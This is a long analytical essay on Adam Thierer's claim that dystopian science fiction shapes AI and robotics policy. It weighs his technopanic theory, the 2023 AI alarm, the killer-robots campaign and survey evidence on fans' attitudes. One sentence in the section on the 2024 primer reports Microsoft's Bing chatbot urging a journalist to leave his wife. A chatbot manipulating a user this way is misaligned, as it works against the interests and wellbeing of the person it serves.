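# Adam Thierer's argument that dystopian science fiction distorts debate over AI and robotics

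## The 2022 essay and its argument

Adam Thierer is an American technology policy analyst who argues that dystopian science fiction distorts public debate over artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics. The online magazine *Discourse* published his essay "How Science Fiction Dystopianism Shapes the Debate over AI & Robotics" on 26 July 2022. Thierer reposted the full text that September in *Why the Endless Techno-Apocalyptica in Modern Sci-Fi?* (2022). He uses "science-fiction dystopianism" to mean the habit of presenting technology in novels, films and television mainly as a source of misery or ruin. Thierer thinks this habit frightens voters and lawmakers, and that fear leads lawmakers to write bad rules.

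When the essay came out, Thierer was a senior research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University in Virginia. According to the R Street Institute's profile *Adam Thierer*, he spent twelve years there, after working at the Cato Institute, the Heritage Foundation and elsewhere, and moved later in 2022 to R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington. He regularly testifies before Congress and state legislatures, so he knows the debates he criticizes first-hand. His colleagues still use the argument. In September 2026, for example, R Street published an op-ed by Steven Greenhut titled *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI*.

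### Permission and precaution

The essay draws on an older dispute over how the law should treat an invention whose effects nobody yet knows. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) reduced the dispute to whether inventors must get official approval before they develop and release something new. Under the precautionary principle, as he defines it, they must, and the law holds a technology back until its developers prove that it will cause no harm. Thierer favours the opposite default, permissionless innovation, under which anyone may experiment unless somebody makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow, and the law deals with problems as they arise.

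His main reason has to do with learning. In Thierer's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), a draft he posted two months before the *Discourse* essay, the key idea is the learning curve: firms make mistakes, fix their designs, cut their costs and end up selling something better. A rule that forbids the experiment also forbids the lesson. Precaution can miss in the other direction too, since a regulator who works from imagined failures will overlook the ones nobody imagined. (In Digital Future Daily's *5 questions for Adam Thierer*, an interview from 2023, he credits much of this outlook to Virginia Postrel's book *The Future and Its Enemies*, which sets "dynamists", who accept a messy and open future, against "stasists", who use law to keep things as they are.)

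Thierer allows exceptions to the default. In the May 2022 draft, he reserves the strictest controls for harms that are, for instance, highly probable, irreversible, catastrophic or directly life-threatening, and he accepts that autonomous weapons meet this test. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he adds that pervasive automated policing with facial recognition may also need precaution.

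Defenders of the precautionary principle object that critics caricature it. In *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, Gilad Rosner of the IoT Privacy Forum and Vian Bakir of Bangor University define it more mildly, as considering possible future harms and acting before they are certain, and they object to rhetoric that equates this with Luddism. *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), a post on the same blog that carried Thierer's drafts, concedes that the principle has many versions and gives no exact instructions for its use. A law that makes developers test a system and publish the results is precautionary in Rosner and Bakir's sense, but it need not stop anyone from building anything. So even good evidence that fear leads to some precaution would not show that fear leads to bans.

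The *Discourse* essay links this dispute to the cinema. It argues that writers described robots before engineers built them, and that most of what they wrote was dark and now influences headlines and popular belief. A fearful public then favours precautionary rules, which, it says, leave a country with fewer inventions, less talent and a weaker position against China. This argument combines claims about what fiction contains, what people believe and what governments do. Counting plots could settle the claim about fiction, but it would not show whether audiences believe what they watch. Even if a survey found that audiences were terrified, it would not establish that any legislator drafted a clause because of that fear.

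### What the fiction contains

Thierer's chronology is well supported. The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.*, a 1920 play, and Fritz Lang's silent film *Metropolis* (1927) featured a memorable *Maschinenmensch*, or machine-human. Drawing on John Jordan, a Penn State business professor who wrote a book on robots, Thierer adds that no other technology, including the internet and atomic energy, was described so much before it went on sale. Stories could therefore have set expectations for robots before anyone could buy one, but the chronology doesn't show whether they did.

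He then lists sixteen films and series with dark portrayals, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Blade Runner*, *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *Black Mirror*. Their plots range from machines leading people into distraction, addiction or sloth to machines enslaving or exterminating everyone. *2001* follows a pattern that particularly annoys him. It portrays its spaceships fairly, but then the onboard computer, HAL 9000, ruins the voyage. Even *Star Trek*, which audiences usually name first when he asks for a hopeful title, later introduced the Borg, cyborgs who absorb other peoples into a hive mind.

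Thierer also names ten or so cheerful exceptions. He opens with *The Jetsons*, a cartoon whose hero has a flying car, a helpful robot called Rosie and a life expectancy of 150. Later he cites *Big Hero 6* and *The Iron Giant* for their kindly robots, R2-D2 in *Star Wars*, the talking car in *Knight Rider*, and *Interstellar* and *The Martian* as exciting films that are not dystopian. Because he picked these titles and the sixteen gloomy ones by hand, the lists cannot establish that dark portrayals dominate, let alone that they have "grown more hostile over time", as he also maintains. Establishing that would require a sample of films from each year and a rule for classifying them. The rule would take some work, since films like *WALL-E*, which is on the gloomy list, can have a lovable robot as the hero.

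Still, most people who watch science fiction will probably accept Thierer's general impression that it is gloomy, and he has a plausible explanation, which is that gloom sells. In *Future Schlock*, an interview James Pethokoukis published in his newsletter in September 2022, Thierer calls Hollywood's writers "rational actors" and doubts that many of them have even heard of the precautionary principle. He admits that he too would be bored by a film in which technology made life slightly better. By his account, the public hardly noticed attempts to offer more optimistic science fiction. Project Hieroglyph, which the novelist Neal Stephenson helped to launch, produced a book of optimistic stories in 2014, and the website The Verge commissioned hopeful stories from ten writers in 2018.

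### What people believe

Thierer offers mostly impressions as evidence that dystopian science fiction affects what people believe. He quotes two headlines, "Robots May Shatter the Global Economic Order Within a Decade" and "If Robots Kill Us, It's Because It's Their Job", as signs that popular culture has influenced journalism. But the headline about the economic order shows no obvious influence from *The Terminator*. He also cites Jordan's observation that fictional robots arouse far more fear than real ones, which people often find "underwhelming". This is awkward evidence for his argument, because if real robots leave people unimpressed, the films have not influenced them very strongly.

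Thierer does raise one serious objection against himself. Aristotle held that tragedy purges the audience of pity and fear, and perhaps robot films do the same, letting people rehearse a worry and go home calmer. Thierer answers that modern science fiction keeps adding to the dread. That may be so, but nothing in the essay tests one possibility against the other. (He pairs the answer with a forecast that machines will not match human knowledge soon, and perhaps never will, which is a separate question from what films do to opinion.)

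Thierer draws support from Jill Lepore, the *New Yorker* writer who attacked dystopian fiction as a literature of "helplessness and hopelessness". Lepore blamed it for helping to unravel the liberal state. Thierer is unsure about that and claims only that such bleak fiction will probably have political consequences at some point. Her argument supports his less than it seems to. The Common Reader's *The Kids Stole Dystopia* describes her subject as dystopian novels in general, including ones about environmental degradation and climate change, and robot films are at most a small part of that. Lepore also complains that such books teach resignation, which would make readers unlikely to campaign for an AI licensing agency, whereas Thierer fears that citizens will demand government action.

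The "Black Mirror fallacy" fits his purpose better. Louis Anslow, who curates Pessimists Archive, a collection of past alarms over new inventions, coined the phrase for two related errors: treating new technologies as much more threatening than old ones with proven harms, and seeing progress as a bigger threat than stagnation. An example is recoiling from a driverless car's crash while taking for granted the daily deaths that human drivers cause. Anslow thinks science fiction has trained people to watch for disasters caused by moving too fast and to ignore those caused by standing still. In *Luddite Populism*, a recorded conversation with Anslow, Tracinski connects the fallacy to false nostalgia and to anti-technology politics on both left and right.

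Anslow's definition is a useful reminder to compare risks. It works best when the new technology has a record to compare with the old one's, as cars do. Without such a record, calling the worry a fallacy assumes that the new risk is overrated, when its size is what people disagree about. The definition alone also doesn't explain where the bias comes from. People might overrate new dangers simply because they are new, even in a world without television.

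Thierer's best evidence of science fiction's influence concerns intellectuals. The philosopher Michael Sacasas coined "the Borg Complex," after the *Star Trek* villains, to describe writers who insist that resistance to technology is futile. After years of friendly argument with him, Thierer ended *Permissionless Innovation* by warning fellow optimists against that habit. He presents the exchange as proof of how deeply science fiction has entered serious debate. It does show this, but in this case Sacasas used science fiction to name a real mistake, and Thierer accepted the criticism.

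Pethokoukis asked whether the genre simply doesn't matter, since the optimistic science fiction of the 1960s was followed by the pessimistic 1970s. Thierer replied that political, social and economic shocks had made the culture ripe for darker stories. If so, events made both the public and screenwriters more pessimistic, and dark films would correlate with dark opinions even if the films had no influence on opinion.

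### What governments do

Pethokoukis also noted that critics of technology rarely specify the controls they want, and asked whether this suggested that science fiction has little influence on policy debates. Thierer said in the same answer that its influence on AI and robotics policy "remains to be seen" and that dystopian stories "clearly shape policy debates". He said that hearings and policy events rarely end without a mention of *The Terminator* or *Minority Report*, and that his opponents often finish by asking whether he has seen the latest *Black Mirror*.

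The two answers are compatible, since a story can shape what people discuss in a hearing without changing the resulting law. But the anecdote is weaker than Thierer thinks. By his own description, an opponent asks the *Black Mirror* question only after having "run out of ideas". Someone who brings up an episode last may well have had the worry before seeing it, and be using the programme as an illustration.

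The essay offers little evidence about government policy on AI. Thierer says that extreme fears have already inspired precautionary controls in the European Union, but he does not show that fiction played any part in them. He also cites a think-tank report on ten ways precaution would slow AI. His worked example is nuclear power, which he takes from *Where Is My Flying Car?* by the scientist J. Storrs Hall. Hall argues that regulation "clobbered the learning curve" for nuclear energy, nanotechnology and aviation in the United States.

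*How To Get the Future We Were Promised*, Thierer's review of Hall's book, gives a longer account. Public attitudes turned in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Licensing of new plants plummeted after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was established in 1975. Career prospects in nuclear physics collapsed while law school enrolment soared, which Hall reads as a transfer of talent from building things to arguing about them. The review also covers Japan, which went from 30% nuclear power to none within fourteen months of the 2011 Fukushima accident. A 2019 study that Thierer cites attributes 1,280 deaths from cold to the higher electricity prices that followed, more than it attributes to the accident.

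If those figures are right, precaution can kill people, and anyone who favours it ought to take them into account. But the figures do not support the claim about fiction. The causes Thierer lists in the review are hostile cultural attitudes, incumbents protecting their interests, trial lawyers and risk-averse rules, not films, and Japan was reacting to a real accident. Other writers doubt that fear was the main cause even in America. The New Atlantis' *A Nuclear Renaissance?* accepts that exaggerated fears of another Chernobyl contributed to nuclear power's decline, but attributes it mainly to unfavourable economics and poor regulation. That account supports Hall's complaint about regulators but gives panic a much smaller role.

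Computing is a more awkward comparison for Thierer. In the same review, he says that information technology attracted huge numbers of workers and investors because people could innovate by default without seeking permission, and that American dominance of the industry followed. *Tron*, *WarGames*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, all on his list of gloomy films, came out during those decades. For twenty years Hollywood showed computers imprisoning or bombing humanity, yet Washington left the computer industry largely alone. Thierer could reply that such films needed a real technology resembling their machines before they could sway debate, and that capable AI now provides one. He may be right, but then the technology itself would explain much of the alarm he attributes to the films.

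Finally, Thierer expects that if hostility to AI persists, gifted people will move into fields that restrict technology, as he thinks they did in the 1970s. In that case, he also expects talent and venture capital to go to whichever countries treat them best, which would benefit China as it races to catch up.

### Concessions, remedies and Bostrom

Thierer enjoys dystopian science fiction and expects to go on doing so. *2001* and *Blade Runner* are among his five favourite films. He also grants that AI has dangers that deserve serious attention and that "some precautions will be needed of a regulatory nature". He objects that the problems screenwriters imagine draw attention away from duller and more pressing ones: how to make drones and driverless cars safer, how to make medical and financial algorithms more accurate, and how to make governments open about their own use of AI.

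For these he proposes that professional bodies and companies build ethical guidelines and best practices into design and keep people "in the loop" at critical stages. If something still goes wrong, injured people can sue in tort or contract, individually or as a class, consumer protection law applies, and many agencies can order a recall. Most of the legal enforcement in this scheme comes after the harm. That suits a faulty drone, where the manufacturer pays damages, withdraws the model and sells a better one, but it assumes that somebody survives the harm and can put it right.

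Thierer argues that if there were even a kernel of truth in the robot apocalypse, we should adopt the radical steps suggested by Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher known for worrying about such a disaster. Those steps are worldwide surveillance of researchers and global censorship of dangerous technical information. Thierer gives Bostrom "great credit" for saying how far he would go, since in his view most critics of technology predict doom but leave out the unpleasant details of preventing it. He wants readers to recoil from these measures and stop treating film plots as a baseline for policy.

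Bostrom had already described his position more cautiously. In April 2019, after he had described citizens wearing camera-equipped "freedom tags" to a conference audience, he told Cherwell that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" (*Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*). He said that if research one day discovers a technology that can destroy civilisation, a general ability to survive such discoveries would require extremely effective policing, backed by surveillance, and better ways to solve the worst global coordination problems. He conceded "huge downsides" to both.

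Thierer's challenge exposes an inconsistency in people who warn of extinction and then propose a labelling scheme. It fails as an argument about the danger itself, because a threat does not become less likely when the only complete protection against it is intolerable. Partial protection also exists. Two months earlier, Thierer himself had accepted one form of it, precautionary limits on autonomous weapons, without calling for anyone to wear a camera.

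## The AI alarm of 2023 and 2024 as a technopanic

OpenAI released ChatGPT four months after the 2022 *Discourse* essay appeared, and by June 2023 *Time* had put "The End of Humanity" on its cover. Thierer had already developed a theory of such alarms in a law review article about the internet, *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013), and in 2024 he and two co-authors applied it to AI. If dystopian films frighten people as much as Thierer claims in the *Discourse* essay, a general theory of panics about technology should give them a large role, but his gives them almost none.

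### Fear appeals, panics and cycles

The theory starts from the "fear appeal", a pattern of argument that Thierer takes from the philosopher Douglas Walton. Someone describes a frightening situation, warns that a certain act will bring it about, and concludes that you should not do it. Thierer applies this to the alarm over MySpace in 2006. The argument was that predators were hunting for children online and may reach those who use social networks, so parents should keep their children off them, and perhaps there should be a law. A bill to ban social networks from schools and libraries won 410 votes in the House of Representatives, then died in the Senate. Thierer answers with a 2002 study for the Justice Department. Of an estimated 150,200 abductions of children, only 115 were the kind parents fear most, in which a complete stranger snatches a child and takes them miles away.

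Thierer calls fear appeals logical fallacies, which is too strong. "The ice is thin, and if you walk on it you will fall through, so don't" has the same form, and it is good advice when the ice is thin. The MySpace argument failed because its first premise was mostly false, and finding that out required counting abductions.

When a fear appeal catches on, it produces what Thierer calls a technopanic, an intense public, political and academic response to a technology, especially to its use by the young. It is a kind of moral panic in which the technology itself is treated as the threat. In his classic work on moral panics in the 1970s, the sociologist Stanley Cohen described how the press stereotypes a person or group as a threat to society's values, while editors, bishops and politicians oppose it and accredited experts announce solutions. Thierer argues that a true panic requires an effort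 to demonize the technology and then to control it.

Thierer considers threat inflation the most crucial device. The political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall define it as an attempt by elites to create more concern than "a disinterested analysis would justify". In November 2011, for instance, a blogger reported that Russian hackers had attacked a water utility in Springfield, Illinois, and disabled a pump. The *Washington Post* ran the story, and a congressman called it "a real wakeup call". Federal investigators then found that a contractor had logged in to check the system while travelling in Russia, and that the pump had failed for unrelated mechanical and electrical reasons.

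Thierer gives six causes for this pessimism. Parents distrust whatever their children have taken up. People remember the past as better than it was. Bad news sells. Interest groups and companies profit from alarm, for example by selling age-verification software or by getting a rival regulated. Intellectuals look down on what the masses enjoy. The last is the third-person effect, which the journalism professor W. Phillips Davison proposed in 1983. People expect a message to influence others more than themselves. Thierer thinks this explains much of the demand for censorship, since would-be censors nearly always want to protect somebody else.

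These causes reinforce one another in what he calls a fear cycle, which nobody has to plan. In a version he takes from the economist Julian Simon, experts repeat a gloomy claim, the media amplify it, the public adopts it, and the next round begins with the claim as something "everyone knows". A cycle may end because people get used to the technology or because a newer fear replaces the old one.

Fiction is not one of the six causes, though the article does show critics using it for insults. Privacy campaigners compared online advertising to Orwell's Big Brother, and a critic of the AOL and Time Warner merger wondered whether that was Big Brother. The activist Jeff Chester called the satellite broadcaster DirecTV, which Rupert Murdoch wanted to buy, a "Digital Death Star", after *Star Wars*. Of the six causes, "bad news sells" comes closest to the argument of 2022, and Thierer quotes the journalist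 Matt Ridley's remark that pessimism "has always been big box office". But he applies it to journalists, authors and campaigners, and does not attribute anyone's fear of the internet to films.

### The primer of 2024

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) applied the theory to AI in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*. Nirit Weiss-Blatt is a communications researcher, and Taylor Barkley directs public policy at the Abundance Institute. They trace the alarm to February 2023, when the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published an unsettling conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged him to leave his wife. Two open letters followed. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence letter that ranked the risk of extinction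 from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

They offer four signs that a piece of writing belongs to the panic:

- quasi-religious language about godlike machines or the end times
- repeated allusions to *The Terminator*, *The Matrix*, *Black Mirror* and the like, followed by open or implied sympathy for violence or uprisings against the technology
- calls for sweeping controls, which may include surveillance of research, military action or global government
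- a tendency to ignore what the rhetoric and the remedies would cost

A footnote to the film allusions cites the *Discourse* essay, so this is where fiction enters the theory. But the appeal to fiction fits the primer's own examples badly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, but the passages that Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote from him mention no films. Peggy Noonan of the *Wall Street Journal* took her imagery from the Garden of Eden. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, wrote that if superintelligence wipes us out it "probably won't be because it turned evil or conscious" but because it is competent and has the wrong goals, which comes close to rejecting the scenario of *The Terminator*. The historian Yuval Harari and two co-authors did put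 the red and blue pills of *The Matrix* in a headline, but their article also used Plato's cave, which expresses a similar worry and long predates cinema.

The clearest case of a writer taking a programme from science fiction is Michael Cuenco, an editor at the journal *American Affairs*, who called in April 2023 for a "Butlerian Jihad". The name comes from the *Dune* books, where humans wage a war that destroys almost all computers, robots and thinking machines. But Cuenco's reason is economic. He proposes to ban advanced AI permanently across multiple industries to preserve "economic security", with national codes for each industry that politicians would find hard to loosen. The books gave him a name for this proposal and perhaps a sense of how far to go, but he hardly needed them to worry about jobs, since workers feared being replaced by machines long before anyone wrote *Dune*.

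Pethokoukis (2026), in *Less 'Dune,' more 'Foundation'*, goes further and says that AI doomers borrowed their script from *Dune*. He thinks Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, a story of patience through crisis, suits America better, so he objects to the choice of story, not to taking guidance from one. He also repeats a theory that Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield came from a ray weapon in *Murder in the Air*, a 1940 film that Reagan acted in, though he says only that he wants to believe it. If the theory is true, fiction made a president want to build a technology, and this is a better example of fiction shaping policy than anything in the primer.

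Weiss-Blatt and colleagues call the reaction a technopanic but accept that algorithms can pose real threats and that many critics argue soberly. They object to scare tactics, which they explain mainly by money and attention. AI companies advertise their products by calling them dangerously powerful. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy has spent nearly half a billion dollars on building a supply of people to fight "rogue AI". An editor at the *Guardian* reported that worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as best-case ones. Many signatories of the March letter cared more about present-day problems than about extinction, and one, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line".

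Only one of the seven media failings listed involves science fiction, which is that journalists treat its plots as credible predictions. The account as a whole explains reasonably well why alarm spread in 2023, but it would need little change if science fiction were left out.

The polls complicate the case for a technopanic, though. A Monmouth University survey, which the primer calls perhaps the most insightful, found that the share of Americans worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence rose from 44% in 2015 to 56% in 2023. Monmouth published the second figure on 15 February 2023, the day before Roose's article and five weeks before the first open letter, so most of the rhetoric in the primer came too late to cause the rise. A Pew survey fits the case better, since the share of Americans more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52%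 in August 2023. But people can be concerned about AI without believing it threatens humanity's existence.

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues count nearly 600 AI bills in the states and nearly 100 in Congress by April 2024. They acknowledge that most governments had yet to act on the radical proposals, and most of the interventions they describe had more ordinary motives. Italy banned ChatGPT for a month over privacy, and two American senators wrote to Meta about spam, fraud and malware. Their best example comes from Britain, where the investor Ian Hogarth proposed in April 2023 confining work on "God-like AI" to a secure "island", and the government put him in charge of its AI taskforce two months later. His appointment shows that someone alarmed about AI could get an influential job, but not that the government adopted his proposal.

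### Inflated compared with what?

Calling a threat inflated means comparing it with its real size. In Thierer's best internet cases, someone had measured that size. Investigators examined the pump, the Justice Department's researchers counted abductions, and other academics discredited a 1995 study that had put pornography at 83.5% of online images. Nobody has a comparable measurement of existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The primer quotes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as saying he has never met anyone in an AI lab who put the risk of "blowing up the planet" below 1%, but it gives no competing estimate. The four signs can't be used to estimate the risk either, because they describe how someone writes, and a writer who often quotes *The Terminator* may still be right about the danger.

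Motives don't settle it any better. A company that profits from seeming dangerous may also be dangerous. And Thierer finds motives for exaggeration among journalists, campaigners, companies, academics and politicians, which leaves it unclear who could carry out the "disinterested analysis" that the definition of threat inflation requires. (Think-tank analysts have convictions too.)

The primer cites Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that human life would end before the century did unless a single world government controlled the major weapons. No such government arose, and humanity survived. This is evidence against anyone who was certain of disaster, but it is much weaker evidence about the size of the risk, since a world with a one-in-three chance of nuclear war would still avoid it two times out of three.

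Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also expected the alarm to subside, since fear in a panic cycle declines as the public becomes familiar with the technology. More than two years later, it had not subsided. In September 2026, Pethokoukis (2026) still used the label in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, this time for people who wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence. On the same day, the R Street Institute posted Greenhut's op-ed, which opens with a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and written that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". This does not refute the theory, which gives no date for the decline. But familiarity was supposed to calm people, and this warning came from someone who had worked at an AI company.

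In 2013 Thierer worried that constant panics, like the boy who cried wolf, would lead the public to ignore real warnings. The label "technopanic" carries a similar risk. Readers who have learned to recognise panic by its style may dismiss a true warning because it sounds like the false ones.

### The comparison with violent media

Thierer's first worked example of a fear appeal in 2013 was the argument that violent films and games make children violent, so children should not see them. His four objections to it apply surprisingly well to his own later claim that dystopian entertainment makes the public fearful.

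Thierer objected that the evidence of cause and effect was weak, and that one thing does not cause another just by coming first. His 2022 essay offers little more than the fact that robot films came before the fear of AI. He also objected that other things influence a violent child, such as upbringing and mental state. The same is true of people who fear AI, and the primer lists many other influences on them. He added that children react differently to the same film, citing Marjorie Heins, a writer on censorship, who observed that one work may lead some viewers to imitation and others to catharsis. Nine years later, he dismissed the Aristotelian possibility of catharsis. Finally, he argued that even a proven influence would not justify a ban, because parents have milder remedies. He is consistent on this point, since the *Discourse* essay does not ask anyone to restrict films.

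The third-person effect, the tendency to think media influence other people more than oneself, is more awkward for Thierer. He enjoys gloomy science fiction and remains an optimist about technology, but he worries about what such stories do to voters and lawmakers. In 2013 he poked fun at a screener for the Parents Television Council, a pressure group, who warned about the dangers of the programmes she rated but said she very much enjoyed *The Sopranos*. Both cases are a reason to distrust anyone's confident estimate of how much films affect other people, though they don't prove that there is no effect. Thierer's argument depends on such an estimate.

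He could reasonably reply that a film can affect a policy debate just by supplying an image that everyone in the room recognises, whereas to make a child violent it must overcome upbringing, conscience and the fear of punishment. An opinion piece on Fox News similarly says that most people have probably thought about AI only in the context of science fiction, so referring to a story is a tempting way to reach them. This influence is also easier to observe than a film's effect on a child, because anyone can search the transcript of a hearing for *The Terminator*.

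The reply does not cover the laws that Thierer fears. His 2013 article gives an example of the evidence he would need for those. In July 1995 *Time* ran a cover story based on the flawed pornography study. Lawmakers waved the magazine around Congress and quoted its figures, and Congress soon passed the Communications Decency Act. A historian can trace the figures from the study to the debate, but the primer contains no similar link between a film and a statute. Even loud alarm often fails to produce a law. The MySpace bill died, and so did several state bills on radio-frequency identification tags, which their most excited opponents had likened to the biblical mark of the beast.

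### Thierer in 2025 and 2026

Thierer's position seems not to have changed since the primer, but his emphasis has moved from stories to regulators and foreign competition. In April 2025, Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee hearing on the Chinese developer DeepSeek that he was stunned by how China had caught up. In May, in *Testimony, Hearing on “AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership”* (2025), he warned another subcommittee that America's AI innovators were "getting squeezed" and blamed "fear-based regulatory policies" from Europe and American states. His September testimony, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), centered on "one simple point", that Congress needed to act promptly.

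The May testimony is itself a fear appeal in Walton's sense. Thierer warns that rules like Europe's would give America a technology industry like Europe's, which he says over-regulation has "decimated", and he concludes that America should not adopt such rules. He may well be right, but he needs evidence for his premises as much as Yudkowsky does.

Thierer opens his July 2026 R Street Institute op-ed, *AI and the jobs apocalypse that wasn't*, with four headlines about robots destroying work, then discloses that they date from 2015 and 2016. He recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would take over the field within five years. Radiologists are still in demand, and in the United States they earn over $500,000 on average. Thierer attributes such failed predictions partly to the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency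 makes something cheaper and so raises demand for it and for the labour that produces it. He also cites Moravec's paradox, that tasks people find easy are often the hardest to automate.

One of the four is the *Telegraph* headline about robots and the global economic order. The *Discourse* essay had attributed the headline to popular culture, a claim nobody could check. In 2026 Thierer treats it as a forecast with a ten-year deadline that has passed.

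## The campaign against killer robots and the evidence on public opinion

The campaign to ban autonomous weapons, which identify and attack targets with little or no human control, borrowed its best-known phrase from science fiction. That makes it a good test of Thierer's claim that dystopian stories shape public opinion of robots. Human Rights Watch called the weapons "killer robots" in the title of a 2012 report, and activists launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots the following spring. Gregory McNeal had already complained in *Forbes* that Human Rights Watch was using "scare tactics" to simplify difficult legal, moral and technological questions.

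Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, interviewed leading advocates and observed key campaign events as a participant for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). She argues that scholars often assert that popular culture influences global policy but rarely observe that influence directly. She was interested in "constitutive" theories, which hold that stories affect politics by shaping what people think a thing is, for instance whether they see an autonomous weapon as equipment or as a soldier.

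The campaigners used films knowingly. Carpenter cites "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", a 2014 post on the campaign's website by Mary Wareham, who also wrote "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots" for Human Rights Watch. In a discussion on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, Carpenter said that, as far as she could tell from talking to campaigners, they had always meant the label "killer robots" mainly to attract the media, and that it seemed to have worked. But a label can attract reporters without frightening their readers, and McNeal's complaint depends on this one frightening them.

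### Testing the label

Carpenter tested that assumption in a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans. She asked how they felt about letting machines make targeting decisions. Half read a question in dry military language about "weapons", and the rest read one about "lethal robots". She then asked whether they supported a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons" or, in the other version, "killer robots". The wording made almost no difference. Most people opposed the weapons, and nearly 40% were strongly opposed. She concluded that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it".

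With only 500 people in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of about six percentage points, so her test rules out a large effect of the label but not a small one. (One reader of the post had the opposite worry, that such "comic-book like language" would make a serious issue easy to belittle. Carpenter replied that she had wanted to test that too, and that the label seemed to do little either way.)

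Kevin Young, a colleague at Amherst, joined Carpenter for a fuller experiment, which they published in 2018 and summarised for Good Authority, a political science site for general readers. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of hit films and franchises they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half the sample answered these questions before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and half answered them after. The order of the questions tested for priming. If thinking about *The Terminator* makes people more hostile to autonomous weapons, those who got the film questions first should be more hostile.

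Priming respondents with questions about films had no significant effect on the sample as a whole, and neither did the phrase "killer robots", even after Young and Carpenter adjusted for other influences on people's attitudes. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and these fans were more strongly opposed if they had answered the film questions first. When respondents explained their views in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction. Most gave philosophical, moral or tactical reasons for not letting machines decide whom to kill.

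Young and Carpenter infer that the public's opposition comes more from "legitimate fears over the weapons themselves" than from scaremongering. They are probably right about the campaign's language, but their experiment provides less evidence about films. Priming measures the effect of a reminder, so if most Americans already picture a Terminator when someone mentions an armed robot, reminding them of the film will add nothing, even if the picture came from the film. Respondents' written answers are evidence against this possibility but don't rule it out, since people don't always know where their fears began.

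The result for fans gives Thierer his best experimental support on this subject. Young and Carpenter could not randomly assign people to grow up watching robot films, so the fans' greater opposition may reflect the kind of people who become fans. But they controlled the order of the questions, and reminding fans of the films apparently increased their opposition. These fans were the most devoted viewers in the sample, however, and such viewers are a small part of the electorate. Thierer himself accepts strict controls on autonomous weapons, so a film that frightened people into supporting such controls would have moved them towards a policy he considers reasonable.

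### Thirteen years of talks

Fear of killer robots has also been slow to produce law. In Geneva on 21 November 2026, after five days of talks, governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference's chair described this as a decision to start drafting an international instrument, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Governments left open whether it would be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel, all large arms producers, opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026).

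The campaign had almost everything that Thierer thinks leads from fiction to regulation. Its name sounded like science fiction, the public disliked the weapons, and the UN Secretary-General wanted negotiations on a treaty to begin by the end of 2026. Pope Leo XIV had also urged quick action. But the talks took place under a convention whose members decide by consensus, so any member could block a treaty, and the countries building the weapons had good reason to do so. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that governments had settled for talking "for the 14th year" while the weapons were already enabling atrocities.

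Thierer could fairly answer that it is unusually hard to pass anything in Geneva. He worries mainly about Congress, American states and the European Union, where a frightened majority can pass laws over the objections of a few. The talks still show that military interests can outweigh a widely shared fear, whatever its source.

### Do science fiction fans fear AI?

Weapons are supposed to be frightening, so it is hard to tell how much films add to people's fear of them. The influence of films is easier to study in opinion on AI in general, because AI also has uses that aren't meant to frighten, such as recommending songs and reading X-rays. In March 2020, the National Opinion Research Center surveyed about 1,900 American adults for researchers at the University of Delaware. UDaily's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* reports that 67% of frequent viewers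 of science fiction wanted more done to develop AI, compared with 55% of people who did not watch it. Frequent viewers were also more likely to expect AI to benefit society.

Those percentages are the reverse of what we would expect if dystopian films simply frightened their audiences, but they don't show that the films made anyone more favourable to AI. People who already like technology probably choose to watch programmes about it, and fans may differ from other people in age, sex or education. Such differences could produce a gap of 12 percentage points even if no film changed anyone's mind. They could also hide a harmful effect, since fans might have liked AI even more without *The Matrix*.

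Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, addressed part of this problem by surveying 1,205 of the same people again that autumn. After controlling for education, income, sex, party, interest in technology news and other traits, they found that the amount of science fiction people watched predicted neither their support for AI in March nor any change in that support by the autumn.

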